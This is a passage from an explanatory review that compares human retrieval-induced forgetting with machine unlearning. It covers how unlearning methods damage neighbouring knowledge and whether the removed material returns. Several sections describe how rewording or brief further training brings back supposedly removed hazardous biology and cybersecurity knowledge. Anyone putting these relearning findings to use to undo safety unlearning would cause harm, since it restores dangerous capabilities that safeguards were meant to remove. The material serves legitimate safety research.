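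However, a keyboard is an unusual thing to memorise. Relearning where one letter is may help a person rule out that key for the remaining letters, which would improve performance without any shared weights. Stone and Jupp mention evidence that position matters. Showing people part of a list normally makes the rest harder to recall, but seeing some words from a learned row helped people recall the others if the words appeared in their original places.

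The evidence from other tasks is less favourable. Atkins (2001) compared two families of memory models in *What happens when we relearn part of what we previously knew*. Networks that adjust their weights to perform well on a whole set of items predict that relearning part of the set will help memory for the rest, while models that add each item to memory separately predict that it will harm it. Atkins tested four additive models, including one that learns by strengthening connections between units that are active together, and then ran a new study that broadly supported their predictions.

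Hinton and Plaut warned that a network given enough training tends to use different units for unrelated items, which would leave little overlap through which relearning some items could restore the others. Even if the untrained memories did become stronger, the relearned ones might come to mind first and block them. A failure to find recovery in people is therefore weak evidence against shared storage.

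Retrieval practice also has mixed effects. Practising *orange* soon after study usually harms recall of *banana*, the opposite of free-lunch learning, but practising it after a delay often helps. Free-lunch learning predicts the delayed benefit because a memory must fade before it can recover, but a reminder of the original setting would explain it equally well. Explaining the immediate loss requires competition between memories during recall, which the linear network lacks.

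### When a half-remembered item gets weaker

Norman, Newman and Detre (2007) built competition into a simulated memory in *A Neural Network Model of Retrieval-Induced Forgetting*. The model has one network for general knowledge, which they liken to the cortex, and another for particular events, which they liken to the hippocampus. Inhibition keeps most units inactive, and its strength rises and falls rhythmically during recall.

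Suppose the cue is *fruit–or___*. When inhibition rises, the weakly stored parts of *orange* drop out, and the learning algorithm strengthens the connections that support them. When inhibition falls, close competitors such as *banana* become active, and the algorithm weakens their connections. What happens to a memory therefore depends on how active it becomes:

| Activity during recall | Effect on the memory | Example |
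|---|---|---|
| Low | Little change | *guava* |
| Moderate | Weaker | *banana* |
| High | Stronger | *orange* |

This explains why common members of a category are forgotten more than rare ones, and why reading *fruit–orange* causes less forgetting of *banana* than recalling *orange* from a hint. The full word supports *orange* so strongly that *banana* has little chance to become active. Norman and colleagues predict one exception, which is that extra study causes forgetting if the two memories overlap heavily.

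The model can also produce forgetting when memory is tested with a new cue. The algorithm weakens the connections among the features that make up *banana*, so *monkey* also becomes a less effective reminder. In older theories of unlearning, by contrast, only the link from *fruit* to *banana* gets weaker. Norman and colleagues acknowledge that the model still has difficulty explaining some findings, including how links between practised and unpractised items protect against forgetting and how long the forgetting lasts.

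By the same principle, forgetting in the Think/No-Think task should occur only when suppression partly fails and the memory becomes moderately active. The memory of *maple* should hardly change if someone keeps the word entirely out of mind, and should get stronger if it comes fully to mind. On the standard inhibition account, successful suppression causes the forgetting.

Detre, Natarajan and colleagues (2013) tested this with brain imaging in *Moderate levels of activation lead to forgetting in the think/no-think paradigm*. They estimated how active each unwanted memory became during the suppression trials and compared that activity with final recall. Moderate activity was associated with worse recall and higher activity with better recall, as the model predicts.

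If this is right, it could help explain why suppression-induced forgetting is small on average and hard to reproduce. An experiment's result would depend on how many memories fell in the middle range. People who suppress too well and people who keep remembering the word would both weaken the effect, and the second group might reverse it.

The study relied on natural variation in activity, so the link could have another cause. A memory that was weak from the start might become only moderately active during suppression and also be harder to recall later. But that alone would make recall improve steadily with activity, instead of being worst at moderate activity. A stronger test would control how active each memory becomes.

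*More is less* reports an experiment on directed forgetting in which people saw a series of pictures, each followed by an instruction to remember or forget it. A visual region of the brain was more active after an instruction to forget than after one to remember, and forgetting was greatest when this activity was moderate. This again suggests that trying to forget can involve engaging with the unwanted material, although being told to forget a picture differs from repeatedly trying to suppress a learned word.

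The principle does not carry over directly to unlearning. In the usual methods, the goal the engineer chooses determines whether training strengthens or weakens an item, regardless of how active the item is. A model might still lose a neighbouring fact that shares weights with the unlearned item, but that fact would not need to be partly active first.

### What a successful simulation can establish

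*Remembering to forget* (Oram and MacLeod, 2001) reproduces the same forgetting with a different model, adapted from one of how the visual system develops. Its ten memory units compete to respond to two sets of ten items. Whenever a memory unit is active, the model weakens that unit's connections from inactive inputs. Practising half of one set therefore weakened the other half, because those items were inactive while the memory units they shared with the practised items were active. The second set had its own memory units and was unaffected.

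The model also predicted when forgetting should disappear, for example when participants studied the items from both sets in a jumbled order or when links connected the sets. Oram and MacLeod tested these conditions in people and found no significant forgetting. Confirmed predictions are stronger evidence for the model than a fit to known results. But these confirmations were null results, and an experiment with few participants can easily miss a real effect; the basic experiment had only 20 participants.

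Hiatt and Jones (2020), in *An associative learning account for retrieval-induced forgetting*, used a different mechanism, in which studying a word strengthens its association with a cue and so weakens that cue's associations with other words. This resembles the older theories that Norman and colleagues rejected, but Hiatt and Jones report that it fits a recent dataset.

The clearest warning comes from the two-step recall model that challenged the inhibition account of suppression. Tomlinson, Huber and colleagues (2009), in *An interference account of cue-independent forgetting in the no-think paradigm*, wrote the chance of recall as

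$$P(\text{recall}) = P(\text{find the memory}) \times P(\text{recover the word once found})$$

A competing response takes a larger share from a weak memory than from a strong one, so suppression should impair weak memories more. Results with the original cue matched this prediction: recall of weakly learned words fell from 73% at baseline to 60% after suppression, while recall of well-learned words fell only from 86% to 83%.

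The model approximated 24 averages using six adjustable numbers. The fit was imperfect. The model predicted 41% recall with a new cue for weakly learned words after key presses, but people recalled 49%. Still, it reproduced the main pattern without weakening any memory, whereas Norman and colleagues explain forgetting with new cues by weakening the memory itself. Either mechanism can produce this forgetting, so we cannot tell from the forgetting alone which one people use.

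Oram and MacLeod acknowledge that a model can show that a process could produce an effect, but is weak evidence that the process is at work. The linear network has the same limitation. It shows that overlap is enough to cause collateral forgetting and recovery, but finding both in a person or a large language model would not prove that overlap caused them.

Shared storage is much easier to test in an artificial network than in a brain, because researchers can read every weight. They could measure how much a removed fact overlaps with its neighbours and predict how much the removal will damage each one. They could then retrain the model on either high-overlap or low-overlap neighbours, and see whether the removed fact recovers more with the high-overlap ones and whether the weights move back towards their old values, as Atkins and Murre found in small networks. If recovery did not vary with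 overlap, this simple kind of shared storage would explain it poorly, even if much of the removed material came back.

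## Experiments on what else a model loses when a concept is unlearned

Unlearning a concept usually damages related knowledge more than distant knowledge, in both language models and image generators. This pattern would arise if related concepts were stored in shared parts of the network. But the most damaged concepts are not always the closest in meaning, and models can often still answer reworded questions about the unlearned concept.

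### How three methods change a model

*Gradient difference* uses the basic two-goal recipe, with ordinary training reversed for the forget set. At each step, the algorithm takes some text from both the forget set and the retain set, and adjusts the weights slightly to make this quantity smaller:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\text{loss(forget text)} + \alpha\,\text{loss(retain text)}$$

A sentence about anthrax becomes less probable if the model loses the fact it states, the vocabulary of bacteriology or some of the grammar, and the algorithm weakens all of these at once. Training on the retain text restores only the knowledge that text uses. The loss on the forget text also has no upper limit, so the algorithm keeps raising it after the model has lost the fact.

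*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) is the method that Li and colleagues used on Zephyr-7B. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h(x_F) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert h(x_R) - h_0(x_R) \rVert^2$$

averaged over forget texts $x_F$ and retain texts $x_R$. Here $h$ stands for the activations at one layer, $h_0$ for the original model's activations at that layer, $u$ for a fixed random direction, and $c$ for how far to push. Sending the activations for all hazardous text towards the same random point leaves the later layers with little to work from, while the second term protects the retain text.

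This loss doesn't define "hazardous", so the changed weights will disrupt how the model processes any text whose activations resemble those of the forget set, which could include a question about vaccines.

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) introduced *erasure of language memory* (ELM), which trains a model with three loss terms. The first trains it to continue forget text as a model with no knowledge of the subject would. The second preserves its behaviour on retain text, and the third keeps its output fluent when a prompt touches on the erased subject. In tests on Zephyr-7B, leaving out the retain term produced the lowest scores on MMLU, the broad exam. The fluency term helped Zephyr but was unnecessary for two larger models.

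Unlike gradient difference, ELM training can settle once the model's predictions match those of a model ignorant of the concept. But the imitated ignorance may be too broad, since a model that knew nothing about weaponising anthrax would probably not know much ordinary bacteriology either.

### Damage at different distances

RippleBench, which Rinberg and colleagues released in December 2025 and later revised, measures what happens between the target and the rest of a model's knowledge. For each concept $c'$, they subtract the unlearned model's accuracy from the original model's:

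$$\Delta(c') = \text{accuracy}_{\text{original}}(c') - \text{accuracy}_{\text{unlearned}}(c')$$

The *ripple curve* is the average of these losses over all the concepts at a given distance $x$ from the target $c$:

$$R(x) = \text{average of } \Delta(c') \text{ over all } c' \text{ with } d(c, c') = x$$

Suppose the original model answers 80% of questions about bird flu correctly and the unlearned model answers 55%. The loss for bird flu is 25 percentage points. Averaging this with the losses for other topics at the same distance gives one point on the curve.

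To build the test, Rinberg and colleagues started with the 1,273 biology questions that Li and colleagues had written as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They used Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, to name the topic of each question, which gave 584 distinct topics. A search program then found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest in meaning to each topic, and Claude extracted facts from the articles and turned them into multiple-choice questions. The result was 352,961 different questions.

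Distance can be either the similarity between numerical summaries of two articles or an article's rank in the search results. The ranks for *Influenza B virus* give an idea of the scale:

| Rank | Examples of articles |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| 500 and above | Lists of films, Berkeley DB (database software) |

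To check the ranking, Rinberg and colleagues asked paid online workers which of two topics was closer to a third. The workers agreed with the ranking 85 to 97% of the time when one topic was very close and the other distant, but only at chance level when both were distant. The ranking is therefore meaningful for broad bands but not for small differences in rank.

They tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open language model. All eight reduced accuracy most near the target, and with nearly all of them accuracy recovered farther from it. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly. Gradient difference and TAR, which trains a model to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge, caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier evaluations had scored the same methods on MMLU and reported little harm.

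The losses at long distances may be partly an artefact of how the questions were counted. Each model had unlearned all the seed topics together, and an article can be far from one seed but close to another. For example, an article ranked 600th for anthrax might be ranked third for ricin. Rinberg and colleagues count its questions at both distances, and they count each question nearly eight times on average. Some damage from nearby targets is therefore recorded as damage from distant ones, which would make the curves look flatter than they are. Counting each article only at its smallest distance would help remove this effect.

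Rinberg and colleagues also conclude that the shape of the curve depends mostly on the method, not the model. The curves for ELM and RMU were each nearly identical across models. The evidence is stronger for ELM, because they ran it on Llama3, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B but describe RMU runs only on Llama3 and Zephyr-7B. They did not repeat the other six methods on additional models.

The length of training also affects the curve. Across eight saved versions of the unlearned Llama3, accuracy under RMU fell steadily, while under ELM it dropped early and then partly recovered.

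### Close neighbours and reworded questions

The RippleBench results also suggest that unlearning removes too little. The models did badly on the original dangerous-knowledge questions but much better on questions about the nearest Wikipedia topics. Their performance suffered much less even on questions about the same topic that were worded differently. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and think that current methods suppress particular phrasings more than the underlying concepts.

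This agrees with Doshi and Stickland's finding that simple rewording can bring back supposedly unlearned answers. But the size of the gap is uncertain, because the two sets of questions differ in more than their distance from the target. In RippleBench, the right answer is C 44% of the time and B 38% of the time. A model that had lost all its knowledge and always chose C would score 44%, compared with about 25% from guessing on the original questions. This bias matters less for the ripple curve than for the gap, because the curve compares two models on the same questions.

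The gap is also much smaller when Rinberg and colleagues measure distance by similarity instead of rank. Rank exaggerates small differences among close neighbours, and some apparent neighbours share only a name. For instance, the nearest article to *Agent Orange* is about an album.

Multiple-choice questions test only whether a model can recognise an answer, not produce one. All the targets came from a single domain, and the models had between 7 and 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the results may not hold for other subjects or much larger models. Rohit Gandikota co-authored both RippleBench and ELM, the method with the smoothest curve, so an independent comparison of the methods would be useful.

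### Unlearning one capital city weakens another

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, examined why unlearning one fact also damages similar ones. They calculated how a model's weights would change to unlearn "The capital of France is Paris", and found that the same change would unlearn "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly.

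The figure is the cosine similarity between two *updates*, the changes to the weights that would unlearn each fact. It corresponds to the overlap *c* in the two-item network described earlier. For a single layer of weights and a single word position, an update is the product of the activations entering the layer and the gradients, the error signals that come back during training. The similarity of two updates is then

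$$\cos(\text{update}_1, \text{update}_2) = \cos(a_1, a_2) \times \cos(g_1, g_2)$$

where *a* stands for activations and *g* for gradients. Neither factor can exceed 1, so a similarity of 84% requires both the activations and the gradients to be at least 84% alike. Sondej and Yang found that the activations in particular were very similar. Most of the activity just before the word "Paris" concerns capitals, countries and the form of the sentence, and the sentence about Madrid shares nearly all of it.

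This similarity is calculated for a small step and does not measure recall. It would equal the relative damage to the Madrid fact only if the two facts had equally large gradients, and it could change as training continues. It also comes from one vivid example, although Sondej and Yang report that unlearning a fact can affect completely unrelated ones too.

Their method, CIR, removes the shared part before changing any weights. It has four steps:

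1. Run the model on the forget set and record the activations and gradients.
2. Find the patterns that recur across many texts, namely the average and the main directions of variation around it.
3. Subtract these patterns, using 24 directions for the activations and 36 for the gradients.
4. Calculate the update from what is left and apply it.

CIR is based on the assumption that a pattern common to many texts is unlikely to be specific to the unwanted fact. It resembles the careful removal in the two-item network, but it works without a list of every fact to protect because it estimates the shared part from the forget set itself.

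Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B and stopped unlearning once the loss on general Wikipedia text rose by 0.1%. Under that limit, gradient difference and another standard method, Circuit Breakers, lowered accuracy on the dangerous questions by at most one percentage point. CIR lowered it far more, and the reduction held up better under further training. However, average loss on general text can hide local damage, as the MMLU average did for virology. A ripple curve for CIR would show whether it also protects the target's close neighbours. They may share patterns with the target that are too rare for CIR to subtract.

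### Losses among personal records

Email addresses, unlike capital cities, have no obvious links in meaning to other facts, so Chen and colleagues used personal data to test whether losses spread without such links. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on news articles and on emails from employees of Enron, the failed US energy company, and then asked it for people's contact details. They applied 19 unlearning methods to only some of the private records, then tested the model on all of them.

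The loss spread almost completely from the records listed for unlearning, which made up only a fifth of the total, to the unlisted ones. Before unlearning, the model gave the right details 14.5% of the time. After gradient ascent with a retain term, which works much like gradient difference, it did so for 0.24% of the listed records and 0.43% of the unlisted ones. This is useful for protecting privacy, since nobody can list every private record in a large body of text, but it also means the unlearning was not selective.

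Chen and colleagues correlated the drop in each unlisted record's probability with three measures of that record's association with the listed records. The correlations below are for gradient ascent.

| Measure of association | Correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Similarity of gradients | 0.73 |
| Similarity of activations, at the layer with the strongest link | 0.36 |
| Closeness in the network of who emailed whom | −0.047 |

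People who wrote to each other often were no more likely to be forgotten together. The model became more likely to produce the address of one person with close ties to the listed group. Forgetting also spread in a second dataset, about fictional authors with no recorded connections.

The gradient result is close to what calculus predicts, because a small step that raises the loss on one record changes the loss on another by the product of their gradients. It is still useful as a check that the prediction holds over the many steps of a real unlearning run. It supports the explanation based on shared weights, though a correlation of 0.73 leaves nearly half the variation unexplained. Some of the spread may also come from the questions' shared template, since the model could have become less likely to answer any question of that form.

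Chen and colleagues also found that forgetting was shallow. With most methods, the activations hardly changed until the last few layers. For the best-performing method of this type, they stayed more than 98% similar to the original model's up to layer 24 of 28. The forgotten details often came back after a little further training.

RMU changed the middle layers more and left less to recover, but it did more damage. The model's score on questions about the news articles fell from 27.4 to 8.4, while its MMLU score fell only from 52.6 to 50.5. Chen and colleagues reduced this damage by steering activations towards those of the model before it had learned the emails, instead of towards a random vector. The news score was then 27.7. This requires a copy of the model that never saw the private data, which engineers rarely have when the data was part of the original training.

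### Image generators

A text-to-image diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written prompt. Engineers erase a concept by changing the weights or by intervening while the model runs. Researchers then prompt the model for other concepts and use a classifier to check whether the images show them.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) tested five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. The tested concepts were related to the erased one in several ways. The table gives the share of images that showed the right concept for three of the methods.

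| Relation, with an example of what they erased and tested | Original | MACE | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks similar (cat, tiger) | 85.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% | 65.4% |
| Artist with a similar style (Van Gogh, Cézanne) | 69.0% | 49.2% | 27.4% | 22.8% |
| Same category (goldfish, guppy) | 92.1% | 66.9% | 60.1% | 36.7% |
| Usual partner (sun, moon) | 88.5% | 70.7% | 64.6% | 57.5% |

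Another method, UCE, preserved 82.7% of the similar-looking objects but still produced the erased object 41.8% of the time. Similarly, adding tigers and panthers to the retain set while erasing cats improved the images of related animals, but cats gradually reappeared.

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, found the same conflict across 13 methods. They erased five concepts, including *horse*, and tested neighbouring concepts, such as *donkey*, and unrelated controls.

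| Method | Target removed | Neighbours preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

No method removed more than 90% of the target and preserved more than 80% of its neighbours. Wang and colleagues argue that none can do both perfectly if the concepts overlap inside the model. Let κ be the share of the target's region of activations that other concepts also occupy, and ε the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target. They prove that the average disturbance to other concepts, γ, must satisfy

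$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

where *L* measures how sharply the images respond to changes in the activations. They estimate κ at 0.81 for *horse* and 0.27 for *castle*, so at the same ε and *L* the minimum disturbance is three times as large for *horse*.

The proof depends heavily on the assumption that successful erasure must shift every activation in the target's region, some of which come from prompts about donkeys. Wang and colleagues checked this assumption on six existing methods, but a future method might use other layers to tell horses from donkeys. In the two-item network, only identical items were impossible to separate. The theorem is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why present methods struggle than as a proof that every method must.

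The choice of neighbours is also a problem, because some are kinds of the concept being erased. The neighbours of *dog* include *puppy* and *labrador*. Those of *horse* include *mare*, which alone accounts for most of the estimated overlap. A model that has unlearned *dog* should not be able to draw a labrador. STEREO preserved only 1.8% of the neighbours of *dog*, compared with 32% for *castle*, but some of that difference reflects successful erasure.

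Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, take the opposite view and count surviving subtypes as failures. After they erased a broad category such as *vehicle*, prompts for its members, such as *car*, still produced vehicles. This happened more than 80% of the time in most of the 11 categories they tried. Accuracy on concepts that should have survived fell from about 92% to between 53% and 67%, depending on the method, with the worst losses for concepts close to the target. For example, erasing *blue couch* also removed *blue chair*.

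*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that methods which use example pictures to define the target concept may also suppress unrelated concepts with a similar shape or pose. In image classifiers, which label pictures instead of producing them, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) found in *Unlearning's Blind Spots* that many methods kept high average accuracy on the remaining classes but did worse on the images most similar to the forgotten class.

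Newer methods cause less collateral forgetting. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a method that completely removed the target concept while accuracy on adjacent concepts averaged 77.8%, higher than with an earlier method designed to protect such concepts.

### Comparison with human forgetting

Unlearning does the most damage to concepts near the target. This resembles retrieval-induced forgetting, in which practising *orange* impairs *banana* more than an unrelated word. But in people, strong links to the practised items usually protect a memory, and the models show no sign of this protection. RippleBench found the largest losses among the closest topics. In the image experiments, concepts that often appear together, such as *sun* and *moon*, were damaged about as much as objects that only look alike.

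This difference may arise because practice strengthens a concept and unlearning weakens it. Practising *orange* can also strengthen *banana* somewhat if the two are linked. With the same kind of link, unlearning one concept would also weaken the other.

The losses that gradient difference caused at every distance and the damage STEREO did to unrelated images look more like the amnesic shadow, which also affects unrelated material. But only the outcome is similar, because the human shadow affects material encountered close in time to suppression. The text a model processes closest in time to the forget text is the retain text, which training protects.

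In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion and measured the effect on 25 others, using 500 images for each. Most of the damage was to related concepts. Erasing *English springer*, a breed of dog, mainly harmed other dogs. But *bell cote* (a small structure that holds church bells) and *oboe* got worse whichever concept was erased, even Taylor Swift or Van Gogh. The original model had drawn these two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most of the others. In people, by contrast, retrieval-induced forgetting tends to spare weak members of a category, such as *guava* among fruits.

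Weakly learned concepts may be more fragile, or every erasure may slightly damage all concepts, with the damage showing only in these two. A concept that the model draws correctly nearly every time can get a little worse and still pass the test, while the same decline would cause more failures in one that succeeds 60% of the time. A finer measure of image quality for the strong concepts could distinguish the two explanations.

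Bui and colleagues also found that erasing one concept could harm another more than the reverse. The simple overlap in the two-item network is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this asymmetry alone. Differences in how strongly the model had learned each concept, or changes in the overlap during training, might explain it. Redirecting *English springer* to a similar breed did less harm to other concepts than redirecting it to an empty prompt, probably because it required a smaller change to the model.

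Erasing a concept can have side effects other than forgetting, such as shifting its properties to another object. Saha and colleagues asked for images of two objects and specified a colour, size or material only for the erased one. When they erased *bench* and asked for a wooden bench and a bird, for example, they got a wooden bird. The other object took on the erased object's property in 52 to 62% of images, compared with about 36% before erasure.

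## Experiments on whether unlearned material returns

A model that has stopped giving an answer may still store it. To test this, researchers train the unlearned model a little further and check whether the answer comes back. In language models it often does, sometimes after training on harmless text that doesn't contain the answer. Researchers disagree about why the answer returns.

### How a relearning test works

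The simplest relearning test trains the model on the removed material itself and measures how quickly it improves. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that this test lacks a reliable baseline. Fast progress could mean that the material was still in the model, or only that the model learns quickly.

They therefore used facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They trained the model to unlearn all of the facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Knowing one event's date hardly helps with another's, so a model that answers the held-out questions correctly has probably kept those facts in its weights.

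Deeb and Roger define full removal strictly. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights would look the same whichever year was correct, apart from random variation in training. Formally, the unlearned weights *U(θ)* and the answer *Y* share no information:

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

They use accuracy on the held-out facts as a practical substitute, and report it as a ratio:

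$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

Because the original model gets the same retraining, a recovery rate above 100% would be a rebound. The lowest realistic rate is well above zero, because the questions have four options and guessing gives a score of 25%. If the original model scores 80%, a model that has lost everything would still have a recovery rate of about 31%.

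Two control experiments support the test. In one, Deeb and Roger invented random birthdays and retrained a model that had never learned any of them. Its held-out accuracy was 31.2% in the best of several attempts, so luck could account for most of the difference from the 25% expected from guessing.

In the other, they taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, which left the stored information untouched. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on others brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore detect knowledge that remains in a model but no longer appears in its answers.

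A failure to recover would be harder to interpret, because if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. An apparent recovery can also mislead. For example, a model that starts giving the same name in reply to every question has not recovered that name. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of small networks, requires a recovered feature to distinguish inputs that contain it from inputs that don't.

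### The 2024 findings

Deeb and Roger used gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to remove dates, exam subjects and questions about dangerous knowledge from Llama 3 8B. In cases where accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%, the recovery rate for facts from the model's original training was at least 88%. The removed dates still largely came back when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%.

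The invented birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning, gave a different result. The recovery rate stayed high under RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a rate this low means a score close to that of the model that had never learned them, so these methods may have removed the information. This was only one dataset, but it suggests that experiments on invented, fine-tuned facts can make unlearning look more durable than it is for ordinary knowledge.

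*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes another 2024 experiment, in which Hu, Fu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*. They then trained it on general descriptions of the characters, which were only loosely related to the passage and did not contain it. The model reproduced the passage. Researchers call this *benign relearning* because the further training is harmless and need not aim to restore anything.

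### Does the topic matter?

If character descriptions can bring back a passage from the same novel, the obvious explanation is that the two share a topic. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) examined this with BLUR, a benchmark that includes training texts at three levels of relatedness to the removed material. For Harry Potter, these were a description of Harry, general text about wizards and magic, and the meaningless filler text *Lorem ipsum*. For a set of famous people, they were text about films and celebrities, text about car brands, and the same filler.

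The scores below are for gradient ascent and measure how much of the original model's answer reappears, in the same order, in the new answer. A score of 1 would mean the whole answer reappears.

| Removed material | After unlearning | After related text | After loosely related text | After filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Famous people | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

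Related text restored the most unlearned material, and Hu and colleagues conclude that relatedness affects how much returns. But text about car brands restored almost as much as text about celebrities, and slightly more with another unlearning method, which is odd if topic is the main cause.

The score counts ordinary words as well as the removed facts, so a model whose output became garbled after unlearning could gain points just by writing normal sentences again. One unlearned model in the study filled its answers with stray symbols.

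Yoon and colleagues found two further problems when they repeated the experiment. The training sets differed in size, so the model trained for more steps on some than on others. BLUR also measured the result at a single point, although scores rose and fell during training. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for every set and took the best score reached during training, related text lost most of its advantage, and for Harry Potter even the filler did about as well.

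### Does the sentence form matter?

Yoon and colleagues think that similar wording is more important than a shared topic. They tested this with TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. After a model had learned them all, they unlearned ten authors and tried to bring back the authors' full names with two kinds of further training:

- other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born;
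- questions that asked for a full name in the same words, but about different authors.

They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer sentence}}$$

The questions with the same wording scored 0.45 on this measure, and the questions about the same authors scored 0.23. The questions with the same wording also restored more names with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, they restored some names quickly. Surprisingly, the questions about the same authors restored none, even though they could contain the missing name, as in a sentence about where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.

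Unlearning had raised the loss more on the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" than on the name that followed. That seems to be why training on the same phrase with other names, which made the phrase likely again, also brought back the missing name.

Yoon and colleagues then reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so the method could not rely on one phrase. After 50 steps of unlearning, the names no longer returned. The model also kept more of what it knew about the other authors, scoring 0.31 on average instead of 0.16.

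This is good evidence that form matters for TOFU, but TOFU is unusually repetitive and the model learned it by fine-tuning. The same explanation is less convincing for BLUR. By the edit measure, the filler text is about as similar to the Harry Potter questions (0.18) as the description of Harry is (0.19). The filler is pseudo-Latin, which does not share a sentence form with English questions, so any two texts would probably have scores about this high.

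### Does training repair damage?

Sondej and Yang propose that unlearning breaks general knowledge that the removed facts share with harmless ones, as in their example of the French and Spanish capitals. Later training on harmless facts repairs the shared knowledge, and the removed fact returns with it. In the two-item network, retraining *b* likewise partly restores *a*.

Researchers examined 50 unlearning runs. In each, they recorded the model's score on dangerous-knowledge questions once its loss on retain text had risen by 0.1%, and then continued unlearning. Later training on different facts from the same field could undo the removal achieved after that point, but not the removal achieved earlier, when unlearning had done no measurable damage.

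This is what the repair explanation predicts, but the evidence is correlational. The removal that lasted also came first in every run, so something else about early unlearning might explain why it lasted. Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trying different values and taking the highest one at which the pattern held, so it needs to be confirmed on new runs.

In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) tested repair more directly in a simpler kind of model. A knowledge-graph embedding stores facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". It has one list of numbers for each entity and each relation, and it scores a fact using the lists for its two entities and its relation. Since every fact about Paris uses the same list for Paris, deleting one fact disturbs the others.

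Fazel and colleagues deleted a tenth of the facts, then continued training on true facts that did not include the deleted ones. They gave the same training to a model that had never seen the deleted facts, and defined *leakage* as the difference:

$$\text{leakage} = \text{gain of the unlearned model} - \text{gain of the never-trained model}$$

The subtraction matters because facts in a graph predict one another, so even the model that was never trained on the missing facts can work out some of them. The scores below come from one run. Each score is an average of 1 divided by the rank the model gives the right answer, so a fact ranked first scores 1 and a fact ranked fourth scores 0.25.

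| Model | Deleted facts before further training | Gain from further training |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with GraphDPO | 0.229 | 0.088 |
| Unlearned with ZeroFisher | 0.253 | 0.063 |
| Unlearned with KAU, their own method | 0.227 | 0.058 |
| Never trained on the deleted facts | 0.224 | 0.038 |

Before further training, the GraphDPO model looked almost like a model that had never been trained on the facts. With further training, it gained more than twice as much as the never-trained model.

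Fazel and colleagues copied parts of the further-trained models into the unlearned ones to find where the gain came from. Copying the lists for entities in the deleted facts reproduced 95 to 105% of the gain, while copying the lists for relations reproduced about 5% at most. This fits the repair explanation, but those entities made up more than three-quarters of the graph, and the never-trained model gained through the same lists.

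A better test varied the amount of damage. KAU includes a term that keeps the scores of neighbouring facts steady, and removing it raised leakage from 0.011 to 0.016 at a similar depth of forgetting. Less damage to neighbours thus led to less recovery, as the repair explanation predicts. It is not yet known whether this holds for language models, which have no separate list for each entity.

### When unrelated text restores nothing

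In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report a result that neither topic nor sentence form explains. They made a model unlearn dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge together, using methods closely related to RMU. Further training on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but training on material from one unlearned domain brought back knowledge of the other. In one version, training on the cybersecurity material raised the biology score from 26.8% to 58.1%, compared with 63.9% before unlearning. Training on the biology material had a weaker effect, raising the cybersecurity score from 25.3% to 33.6%, compared with 43.3% before unlearning.

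This may be because the model had learned to suppress both domains in the same way. Similar topics or wording are a less likely reason, since biology papers and software pages have little in common. These methods train the model to push its activations for unwanted text in a chosen direction, and retraining on either domain could teach it to stop. Deeb and Roger's results also fit this explanation, because they had applied unlearning to both the facts used for retraining and the facts they tested.

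Dang and colleagues' result is weaker evidence against the repair explanation than it seems. They had also used Wikipedia text as the retain set, so unlearning had preserved the model's performance on that text and left little to repair. Unrelated text can restore unlearned material in other conditions, as the mathematics problems did in the LessWrong experiment described earlier.

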